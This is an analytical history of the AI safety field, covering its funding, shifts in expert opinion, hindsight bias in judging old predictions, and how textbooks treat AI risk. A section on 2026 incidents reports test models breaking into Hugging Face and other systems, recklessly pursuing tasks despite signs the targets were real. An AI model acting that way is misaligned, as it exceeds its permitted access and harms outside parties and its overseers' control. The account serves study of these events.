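In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority, estimating at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution within twenty years. It knew of no other private donor on Musk's scale, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases, collects early estimates of spending: about $9 million by the whole field in 2017, and about $40 million by effective altruists alone in 2019. Different people made the two estimates, but even a rough fourfold rise in two years is large, and it came well before ChatGPT.

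The donors' own records give these totals:

| Donor | Period | Total | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2015 to about May 2025 | Over $450 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| Coefficient Giving (its new name) | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and training people for the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | The same |
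| FTX Future Fund | February to June 2022 | $132 million | All its causes, with $20 million for AI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | Just under $35 million | Longtermist projects, including AI |

The first figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the next three from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the last from EA Funds. The rows can't be added up, because the periods overlap and some include money promised for later years. Still, funding has grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026) reports that the foundation gave just over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. The foundation now expects to commit about that much to AI in a single year.

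Open Philanthropy spent about $7.5 million on the four classes of student fellows from 2019 to 2022, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. It spent much more on policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, when CSET had almost no other funder.

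Bordelon (2023) revealed in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute, which started with $2.9 million from the foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Bordelon's report for Fortune, wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants, though few people who dealt with a fellow would have thought to check it.

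This reporting proves that the donors bought access. It is harder to show that they changed a policy, because an office that accepts a fellow on AI risk may already be interested in the subject. One official in the Examiner's story, Ben Buchanan, joined the government from CSET while Georgetown went on paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy also claimed influence, writing in a review of 2023 that its grantees had organised the extinction statement and contributed to the British summit and the American executive order on AI. Critics and donors thus agree that the money mattered, but a foundation reviewing its own year and a reporter writing about billionaires both have reason to exaggerate that influence.

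Donors have had difficulty spending their money, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain the field's growth. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was not sure it would find any very large projects to fund. Ten years later Coefficient Giving writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Money can train students and pay people who want to do this work, but their motivation has to come from something else.

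### The fall of FTX

When Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. It gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022). Some of these grants changed people's careers. One law student was choosing between a law firm and policy work on biological weapons. The fund approved a grant within a day, in time for the student to turn the firm down.

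Then FTX went bankrupt in November. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff had resigned, writing that they were "devastated" that it would probably not honour many of its grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute relayed a Reuters report that some university researchers never received money they were counting on, while others were trying to return theirs before a court could order them to.

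The field grew in 2023 after losing this donor, but this is only weak evidence that it hadn't depended on the donor, because other funding was available. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety before August 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, and a fund that Tallinn mainly finances gave about $30 million, more than half of everything it had given to AI safety since 2019. Beckstead and colleagues had expected that other donors would otherwise have funded most of the best projects their staff chose. Bankman-Fried's companies had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, more than fifteen times the Future Fund's AI grants, and Anthropic kept that money. The field survived losing one donor while others gave more, and nobody knows how it would have coped without any donors.

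ChatGPT came out nineteen days after the bankruptcy, which weakens the test further. It is hard to tell whether the field recovered because of loyal donors or because of the chatbot.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to invent deep learning, is the best single case for better AI as the cause of the field's growth, because he already knew the arguments. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he writes that he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019 and understood it, but carried on as before because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

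When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 seemed to reason better still, though its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He was now 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He signed the open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, started reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME calls his reaction to ChatGPT "visceral", which suggests a more sudden change than he describes, but it also reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

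Donations don't explain Bengio's change of course well. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila, the institute he founded. But the grant came too late to cause the change if it was made after the spring of 2023, and if it was made before ChatGPT's release, it had not been enough to change his course by then.

Better AI alone was not enough to change Bengio's mind. His colleagues used ChatGPT too, and he spends much of the essay wondering why so many of them still disagree with him. The arguments he had read in 2019 gave him a way to interpret what he saw, but they did not change his mind until he had used the chatbot.

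The extinction statement of May 2023 combined all three causes. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, the lead signatories were Hinton and Bengio, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading labs. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received $4 million from Open Philanthropy the month before, but such funding probably could not have secured Bengio's signature a year earlier.

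### Work the donors did not pay for

The companies pay for their own safety teams from revenue or investors' money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million on these teams in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied a guess at each team's size by roughly twice a typical salary, to cover offices, computers and taxes. The $32 million would be about two thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave that year. By the same method, the 373 safety staff in Olson's 2026 count would cost $150 million to $220 million a year, though Olson used a broader definition of safety work.

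Once a company has a product, it has ordinary reasons to employ such people, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them. We would expect this if better AI caused the growth. But donors had funded some of the training and early research that these teams drew on, so the companies' spending isn't wholly separate from the donors'.

Governments started spending on AI safety after ChatGPT was released. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. The taskforce became the first AI Safety Institute, and other countries founded their own. The timing again suggests that better AI caused the growth, though ministers also heard from organisations that the donors supported.

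Countries where these donors gave little would make a cleaner test, but they are hard to find. Frazier found in 2024 that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had voiced concerns that began in the AI safety community, but effective altruists and their money had already reached most of these places. Even in Australia, Open Philanthropy recommended about $580,000 for a group that lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI. China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, but a government can sign such a text for diplomatic reasons, and the donors were active in China too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, has supported discussions between Americans and Chinese about AI and arms control. A historian would need to find Chinese researchers who became worried before any of these contacts, and ask them why.

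The public is a better test, because donors mostly ignored it for about ten years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that they instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions. In research by the Seismic Foundation, the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damaged relationships. Better AI made ordinary people worry too, but about other things. Fear of extinction is most common among the people the arguments and the money reached, which is some evidence for both explanations.

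### Do companies profit from fear?

Some critics think AI companies are the real beneficiaries. A firm that says its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. Strict rules could hurt small competitors more than large companies with many lawyers. Bordelon's article suggests that a focus on apocalypse may help leading companies with ties to the donors and draw attention away from other problems. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the AI safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors.

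The claim that companies spread fear of AI for profit does not explain where the fear came from, because Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous superintelligence ten years before DeepMind existed. Companies could profit from a fear they did not cause, so critics would also need to show that companies spread it in order to profit.

Those who argue that AI companies backed safety for the publicity have some evidence from 2023. The heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction risk, which proposed no law and committed them to nothing. That autumn Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund for safety research, and in December OpenAI added $10 million of its own. These sums were small for such companies, and the announcements brought them good publicity.

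Since then, much of the industry has spent far more on fighting regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. If companies profited from fear of AI, they would be unlikely to let their executives pay to discredit it. Anthropic is the one company for which the accusation is harder to dismiss, because it might gain from rules that its competitors dislike more. Anthropic replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

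Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told The Washington Post that people who warn about AI aren't trying to help the labs. He has no reason to defend OpenAI, though he is one of the people under suspicion. He conceded that many in the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too slow to propose anything that would really hurt them. Daniel Filan was sharper, saying in *Big Picture AI Safety* that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Both think the fear is sincere, but complain that those who feel it built a profitable industry and now find it awkward to oppose.

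### Which explanation fits which period

Filan's comparison also explains why historians can't neatly divide the credit. Arguments persuaded donors, some donors helped the labs, and the labs' success made the arguments more persuasive and increased donations. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who backed DeepMind. Musk, already worried about AI, paid for much of OpenAI's early work, and Transformer reports that *Superintelligence* was part of the reason OpenAI exists. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. OpenAI then released the chatbot that changed Bengio's mind. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants now cites rapid progress and the companies' "unprecedented revenue growth" as reasons to give faster.

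Causes like these strengthen each other's effects. Suppose a field of 100 people would grow to 150 with better arguments alone, or to 150 with more money alone, but reaches 400 with both. Each cause alone would have brought in 50 of the 300 newcomers. The other 200 joined only because the field had both, so counting grants or papers can't show how to divide them between the two causes.

One can still say which cause mattered most at a given time. Before 2015, arguments best explain who joined the field. Nobody joined for the pay, and the AI systems of the day frightened hardly anyone. The absence of those two motives also explains why so few people joined.

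Of the three explanations, money best fits the field's growth from 2015 to 2022. Donors created fellowships, institutes and salaried posts while most AI researchers, including Bengio, still thought human-level AI was far away. Deep learning was improving throughout, but better AI alone would not have put fellows in congressional offices. The arguments still mattered, mainly because they had persuaded the donors.

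Since 2023, better AI has been the main cause of the field's growth. Senior scientists and governments took up the subject within months of ChatGPT's release, and researchers moved towards experiments on existing models. Most safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences now seem to come from people with no link to the field's specialist organisations or donors. Policy groups and independent nonprofits are the exception, since many still depend on grants. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, almost as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024.

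## Old predictions, hindsight and claims of vindication

Better AI brought new people into the field after 2023 and changed how people read the field's old texts. A warning from 2008 that most AI researchers ignored can now look like foresight, and readers can easily overlook a mistaken forecast in the same text. Both sceptics about AI and those who warned about it often end up writing vindication narratives, histories told to show that one side was right all along.

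### Knowing how it turned out

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group did not know the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened.

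In one version of Fischhoff's experiment, students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. False reports had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among those who didn't know the result. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed that the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered.

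Fischhoff's later experiments are more worrying for historians. He asked new students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who really didn't know. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had said, the gap was 8.7 points. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A researcher's memory that in 2008 they expected AI like today's is therefore weak evidence unless something written that year supports it.

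FORRT's page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but two later ones did not. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many experiments with other designs, so these failures cast more doubt on Fischhoff's materials than on the bias itself.

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield criticised a similar habit among his colleagues, who told the past as a story of progress towards the present. They sorted people into those who had helped progress and those who had obstructed it, and credited the helpers with aims they never had. Religious toleration in Europe, for example, came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, most of whom didn't want it, and Luther had not set out to achieve it.

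The Singularity Institute's founders first wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as they could. Horvitz, who convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, went on to start a hundred-year study of AI's effects. Neither fact fits easily into a Whig history of AI safety, which would work backwards from today's safety institutes and treat the Singularity Institute as part of progress and the panel as an obstacle to it.

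### Four hits out of forty

Suppose a writer makes forty predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true. On average four will come true, and the chance of at least one success is more than 98 per cent. A historian who quotes only the successes will make the writer look prescient. Four successes out of forty is an excellent result if the writer gave each prediction a 10 per cent chance, but a terrible one if the writer was sure of them all. Readers who see only the successes can't tell which it was.

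Futurists know that predictors can seem accurate by mentioning only their successes. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) describes the predictor who complains that "I predicted xyz, and no one listened" without mentioning dozens of failures. The same selection happens across a group. If a hundred people each make one such prediction and about ten are right, journalists will want to interview those ten.

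To test old predictions fairly, a historian starts with the original dated text, since later accounts can contain mistakes. For example, Yudkowsky retold the Gurkha experiment in a LessWrong post, *Hindsight bias*, but a reader couldn't find it in the paper he cited because Fischhoff had published it in a different paper that year. The historian then lists every prediction in the text, including the dull and embarrassing ones, and decides what would count as a success before checking any of them. Finally, the historian compares each prediction with what other informed people expected at the time, since a correct forecast that everybody shared shows no special foresight.

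A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend more on the scoring rule than on the predictions. Kurzweil judged that 86 per cent of his own predictions for 2009 were right, whereas Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because they counted different predictions.

A set of forecasts from 1995 avoids some of these problems, because seven people answered the same questions at the same time. They were Extropians, including Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom, and the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Among other things, they estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. Tabarrok reviewed their answers in 2023. Neither of those two things has happened in the 31 years since the forecasts, so any predicted dates that have passed were wrong,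 and later ones can't be judged yet.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias is a better test for AI, because both took superintelligence seriously but made opposing claims about how it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world after its AI began to improve itself. Hanson expected many groups to advance together, each depending on what the others had learned.

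| Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a small team with a few deep insights would build the decisive AI | Wrong so far, since the leading models come from large companies |
| Yudkowsky: it would need little computing power | Wrong so far |
| Yudkowsky: it would then improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up | Open, because he gave no date |
| Hanson: computing power and "content", meaning data and knowledge, would matter more than clever design | Mostly right |
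| Hanson: Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people typed in by hand, was a promising approach | Wrong |
| Hanson: no single project would get far ahead of all the others | Right so far |

Hanson does better on this short list, but a different choice of claims would change the score. He also thought that computer copies of human brains were a likely route to machine intelligence, but language models reached it first. Neither he nor Yudkowsky expected large neural networks trained on text. Hanson's remarks about content fit these networks better, though a single general design learns nearly all of that content, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

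Much of the material used against Yudkowsky comes from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gives page numbers for the book version of the debate, but the quotations still need checking. Garfinkel presents Yudkowsky's phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" as part of the 2008 debate, but he said it in a live rematch in 2011, which the book also includes. Garfinkel also writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. That number came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, and that bringing the AI to its critical point would take "some number of years". Garfinkel prints the full answer in a footnote and argues, reasonably, that the prediction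 is extreme even with those qualifications.

Yudkowsky supported his view by pointing out that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and he thought that a small improvement in the design of the brain explained most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Garfinkel replies that a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing power, and deep learning has mostly borne this out.

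Both men look better when compared with what others expected. In 2009 the AAAI panellists were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and few AI researchers were arguing about how one would unfold. Both men have also claimed support from later events. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games and became better than any person, was evidence for his side. Hanson answered that success at one game showed little about general intelligence. Neither had said in 2008 what a Go program would prove, so they were deciding how to judge the result after seeing it.

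### Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel wrote the post because Yudkowsky had recently announced that humanity was almost certain to die from AI, and many effective altruists seemed to believe it largely on his authority. Garfinkel, who put the risk this century at a few per cent, argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than one from any other clever person who had studied the subject for years.

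Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, likely causing extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also announced a programming language, Flare, which would supposedly solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel also cites the debate with Hanson and argues that Yudkowsky treated his early case for AI risk as close to decisive when it still had large gaps.

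Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast looks a little less odd beside others of its time. In the same essay, he reported that Drexler's rough estimate was 2013, so his own guess was ordinary among people who believed in the technology. It was much bolder by the standards of chemistry, where Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in the field, argued in 2001 that machines like Drexler's could never work.

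Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. They show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong but not how often, and a list chosen for its successes would have the same fault. Garfinkel later said he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that he couldn't defend the broader claim without a full review, which he didn't want to take the time to do. Nobody else seems to have published one.

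Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, objected strongly. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry," and that most people have no bad predictions on record because they never made bold ones. He added that hindsight bias makes it hard to see how much worse others would have done at inventing the arguments. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be a reliable judge of probabilities, and that a pioneer may be early because he is too confident.

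Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wanted readers to correct for that and then take Yudkowsky's whole view of the problem seriously, while Garfinkel wanted them to give Yudkowsky's probabilities less weight. Another commenter explained why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the risk is 50 per cent.

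### Did language models refute the early warnings?

Another dispute is about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues originally predicted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined asking a magical device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device throws her out in an explosion, because the request left out almost everything you wanted. By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally typed, and some readers concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong.

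*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a more careful version of this case. Barnett separates the problem of producing a function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about that function's output. Barnett argues that MIRI's writers expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 shows the first is easier than they thought, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer.

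People at MIRI reply that they worried an advanced AI wouldn't care about human values, and never doubted that it would understand them. Bensinger, who works there, made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. MIRI's technical agenda also warned that it isn't enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", and compared such a system to people who know why sex evolved and use contraceptives anyway.

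Barnett accepts all of this, and says that MIRI did not expect AIs to lack an understanding of human values. But he found old texts that also treat specifying the goal as a serious difficulty. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. He first explained the flood by saying that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. Even in Bensinger's essay, the genie cares very much about the goal its programmers gave it and doesn't care that they meant something else.

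Judging by the texts, Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers described both problems. It is less clear how much we can learn about either from GPT-4. A function that works well in conversation might fail once a superintelligence searches for the outcome that scores highest on it, because even a small error could then determine the whole result. The old warnings were mostly about that situation, which nobody has yet tested.

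One prediction that did fail concerned the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." On this view, AI would understand language too late for anyone to use that understanding to help with alignment. Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 in language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

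Yudkowsky has since attached a note to his 2007 essay explaining what he meant. Some readers found the note unconvincing, and one argued that somebody who read the essay in 2024 would know what it said better than somebody who remembered it from 2008. An author still knows his own intentions best, but Fischhoff's results are a reason to prefer the text when it conflicts with his later account. Those results also apply to Barnett's memories of LessWrong. A year later, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about what people there commonly believed around 2015. Establishing that would take a survey of old posts and comments.

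### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people saw the break-in as a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed hacks of their own, which analysts quoted in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) found seriously worrying. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), an expert said that what happens inside AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside them.

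Nobody in this coverage seems to have said outright that the hacks proved Yudkowsky or Bostrom right. Calling them a "warning shot" is a claim about what may happen next. But the words "rogue" and "broke free" make it easy for readers to draw the connection themselves, so it is useful to check which earlier text the incidents resemble.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet by mistake. The models discounted signs that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. These cases don't closely match Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. They fit Omohundro's argument about acquiring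 resources a little better. The closest match is probably the harmful side effects and unsafe exploration described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did not rely on an argument about extinction.

The technology lawyer Jess Miers (2026) argues instead that security engineers moved too fast and misconfigured their own tests. Miers compares the models to a robot dog that nudges open a door already ajar. In Miers's account, the companies prefer the "rogue AI" story because the truth is embarrassing. Miers also mentions a Claude model that apparently tried several times to abort its mission but had no built-in way to stop. Poor configuration explains how the models reached outside systems, but not why Anthropic's models carried on after seeing evidence that those systems were real. Both the engineers and the models could be at fault.

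The incidents are also a selected sample. Companies announced the tests that went wrong, but outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended without trouble, so the hacks show that such behaviour happens but not how common it is.

### The sceptics' predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the same methods to assess predictions from both sides, including Omohundro's warning and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 argument that AI was about to run into serious trouble. It concludes that experts in general were overconfident. Two of its three authors worked on AI risk at FHI, so they were partly criticizing their own side.

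Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, has made his forecasts unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050 and promised to score them every year without editing the originals. *Predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of these reviews. The one weakness of his method is that he scores his own predictions. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted ChatGPT and similar systems as a success. But large language models are deep learning, so a stricter scorer would have called this a miss or left it open. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories saying the era of deep learning was over. Such stories did appear, so this prediction was correct, although the stories themselves were wrong.

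Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. As a forecast of progress, the title was badly wrong. The essay argued that larger networks alone would not become trustworthy or truly understand what they read. The claim about trustworthiness has held up better than the title, since language models still state falsehoods with confidence. In November 2024, after reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains, Marcus announced that his prediction was "CONFIRMED". Within weeks, OpenAI showed a model that did far better on hard problems because the company had trained it to reason at length. Marcus could fairly say that this model wasn't simply a larger network, but people who read only his headlines would have expected AI to stall.

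At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet that is much easier to score. He and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a prize-worthy book and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

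## General histories of AI, Wikipedia and other reference works

Most people learn about AI's past from a general history, a textbook or an encyclopedia, rather than by checking how accurate old forecasts were or looking up what Yudkowsky wrote in 1999. Anyone writing such a work has to decide how much space AI safety deserves alongside everything else.

### Danger in the last chapter

General histories of AI have mostly given danger little space and put it near the end:

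| Book | Where risk appears | Who represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Pamela McCorduck, *Machines Who Think* (1979) | Two late chapters | Weizenbaum and Fredkin |
| Daniel Crevier, *AI* (1993) | The last chapter, on "silicon challengers" | Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to surpass people |
| Margaret Boden, *Mind as Machine* (2006) | None of the seventeen chapters, though one deals partly with military funding | Critics of AI such as Weizenbaum |
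| Nils Nilsson, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) | A short section called "But Should We?", among other objections to AI | Weizenbaum |
| Michael Wooldridge, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) | Two of the nine chapters | People who fear a takeover, then people who study present harms |

McCorduck knew many of AI's founders and interviewed them in the 1970s, and historians still use what they told her. McCarthy, for instance, recalled that everyone at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most histories treat as the start of the field, was "pretty stubborn" about their own ideas. Fredkin told her that it would be very hard to keep a machine as your slave if it were a million times smarter than you. Their exchange is probably the 1979 discussion that appears in *Timeline of AI safety*.

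Most of these books cover Weizenbaum more than Fredkin. Weizenbaum had a different worry, that people would hand machines decisions that need human judgement and compassion, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's. Someone who read only the older histories would therefore think the main danger was people misusing computers that work as instructed.

Leaving the dangers of AI to the last chapter also makes them look like a question about the future. Good's papers and the Serbelloni meeting belong in the middle of the story, with the other events of the 1960s and 1970s.

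Boden's books show how the subject became harder to leave out. Her two volumes of 2006 have more than 1,600 pages but no chapter on losing control of AI. The last of the seven chapters in her short introduction of 2016 is about the "singularity", the point at which machines would surpass people. She doubted that it would come, but by then *Superintelligence* had appeared and readers expected an answer. Wooldridge is also a sceptic, and makes this clear in the chapter titles "How We Imagine Things Might Go Wrong" and "How Things Might Actually Go Wrong".

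### Four editions of a textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has been the standard textbook since 1995. The first edition covers risk in a short final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", which reaches no firm conclusion. The second edition (2003) has a section on ethics and risks that lists six risks, from lost jobs to the end of the human race, and quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine.

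The third edition (2010) adds discussion of Omohundro and Yudkowsky, including Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. It also repeats the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Yudkowsky was therefore in the standard textbook four years before *Superintelligence* came out, and by 2010 he was less of an outsider than his admirers or critics tend to suggest.

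In the fourth edition of their textbook (2020), Russell and Norvig changed their account of what AI researchers should try to build. The earlier editions assumed that a designer gives a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. In the new first chapter, they call this the "standard model" and reject it because people can't state what they want completely and correctly. They argue that a machine should instead remain uncertain about people's preferences and learn them. Later chapters give some of the mathematics, and "safety" appears in a chapter title for the first time.

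By 2020 Russell had founded a research centre at Berkeley around this idea and published *Human Compatible*, so the fourth edition is better evidence that he had changed his mind than that AI researchers generally had. But it did introduce students to the argument in the first chapter.

### Why historians write about power

Academic historians have asked different questions about AI, mostly about money, institutions and control. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column for a computing magazine, the historian Thomas Haigh describes AI as originally "a brand" that researchers at a few elite universities used to win support and prestige. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, worked on AI, and they founded the three leading American AI centres. Haigh thinks AI's biggest contributions to computing were tools such as McCarthy's programming language, Lisp.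 He mentions present-day fears about AI only in his opening paragraph.

Haigh also helps to explain why so many later writers overlooked Wiener. As AI's leaders built their field, they excluded some of the topics and approaches of Wiener's cybernetics, and AI students then learned a tradition in which he had little place. Haigh doesn't draw this conclusion, but it would explain why Wiener is missing from Muehlhauser's timeline and the main text of Burden and colleagues.

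A history focused on institutions can also leave out a warning. Haigh discusses *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers, because its author, Edmund Berkeley, believed that every computer was already thinking. Haigh doesn't mention the book's last chapter, which is about how society might control such machines.

*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a 2023 issue of the journal BJHS Themes, places AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s and presents it as a way for states and companies to consolidate power. The issue's four themes are hidden labour, the shaping of users' behaviour, "disingenuous rhetoric" and "cognitive injustice", in which narrow definitions of intelligence discredit what marginalised people know. Its fourteen articles range from Soviet psychology to machines that estimate the fat on live cattle. Only Powell's article on the Serbelloni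 meeting comes close to AI safety. The introduction notes that the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for that meeting, was also a main funder of the Dartmouth workshop.

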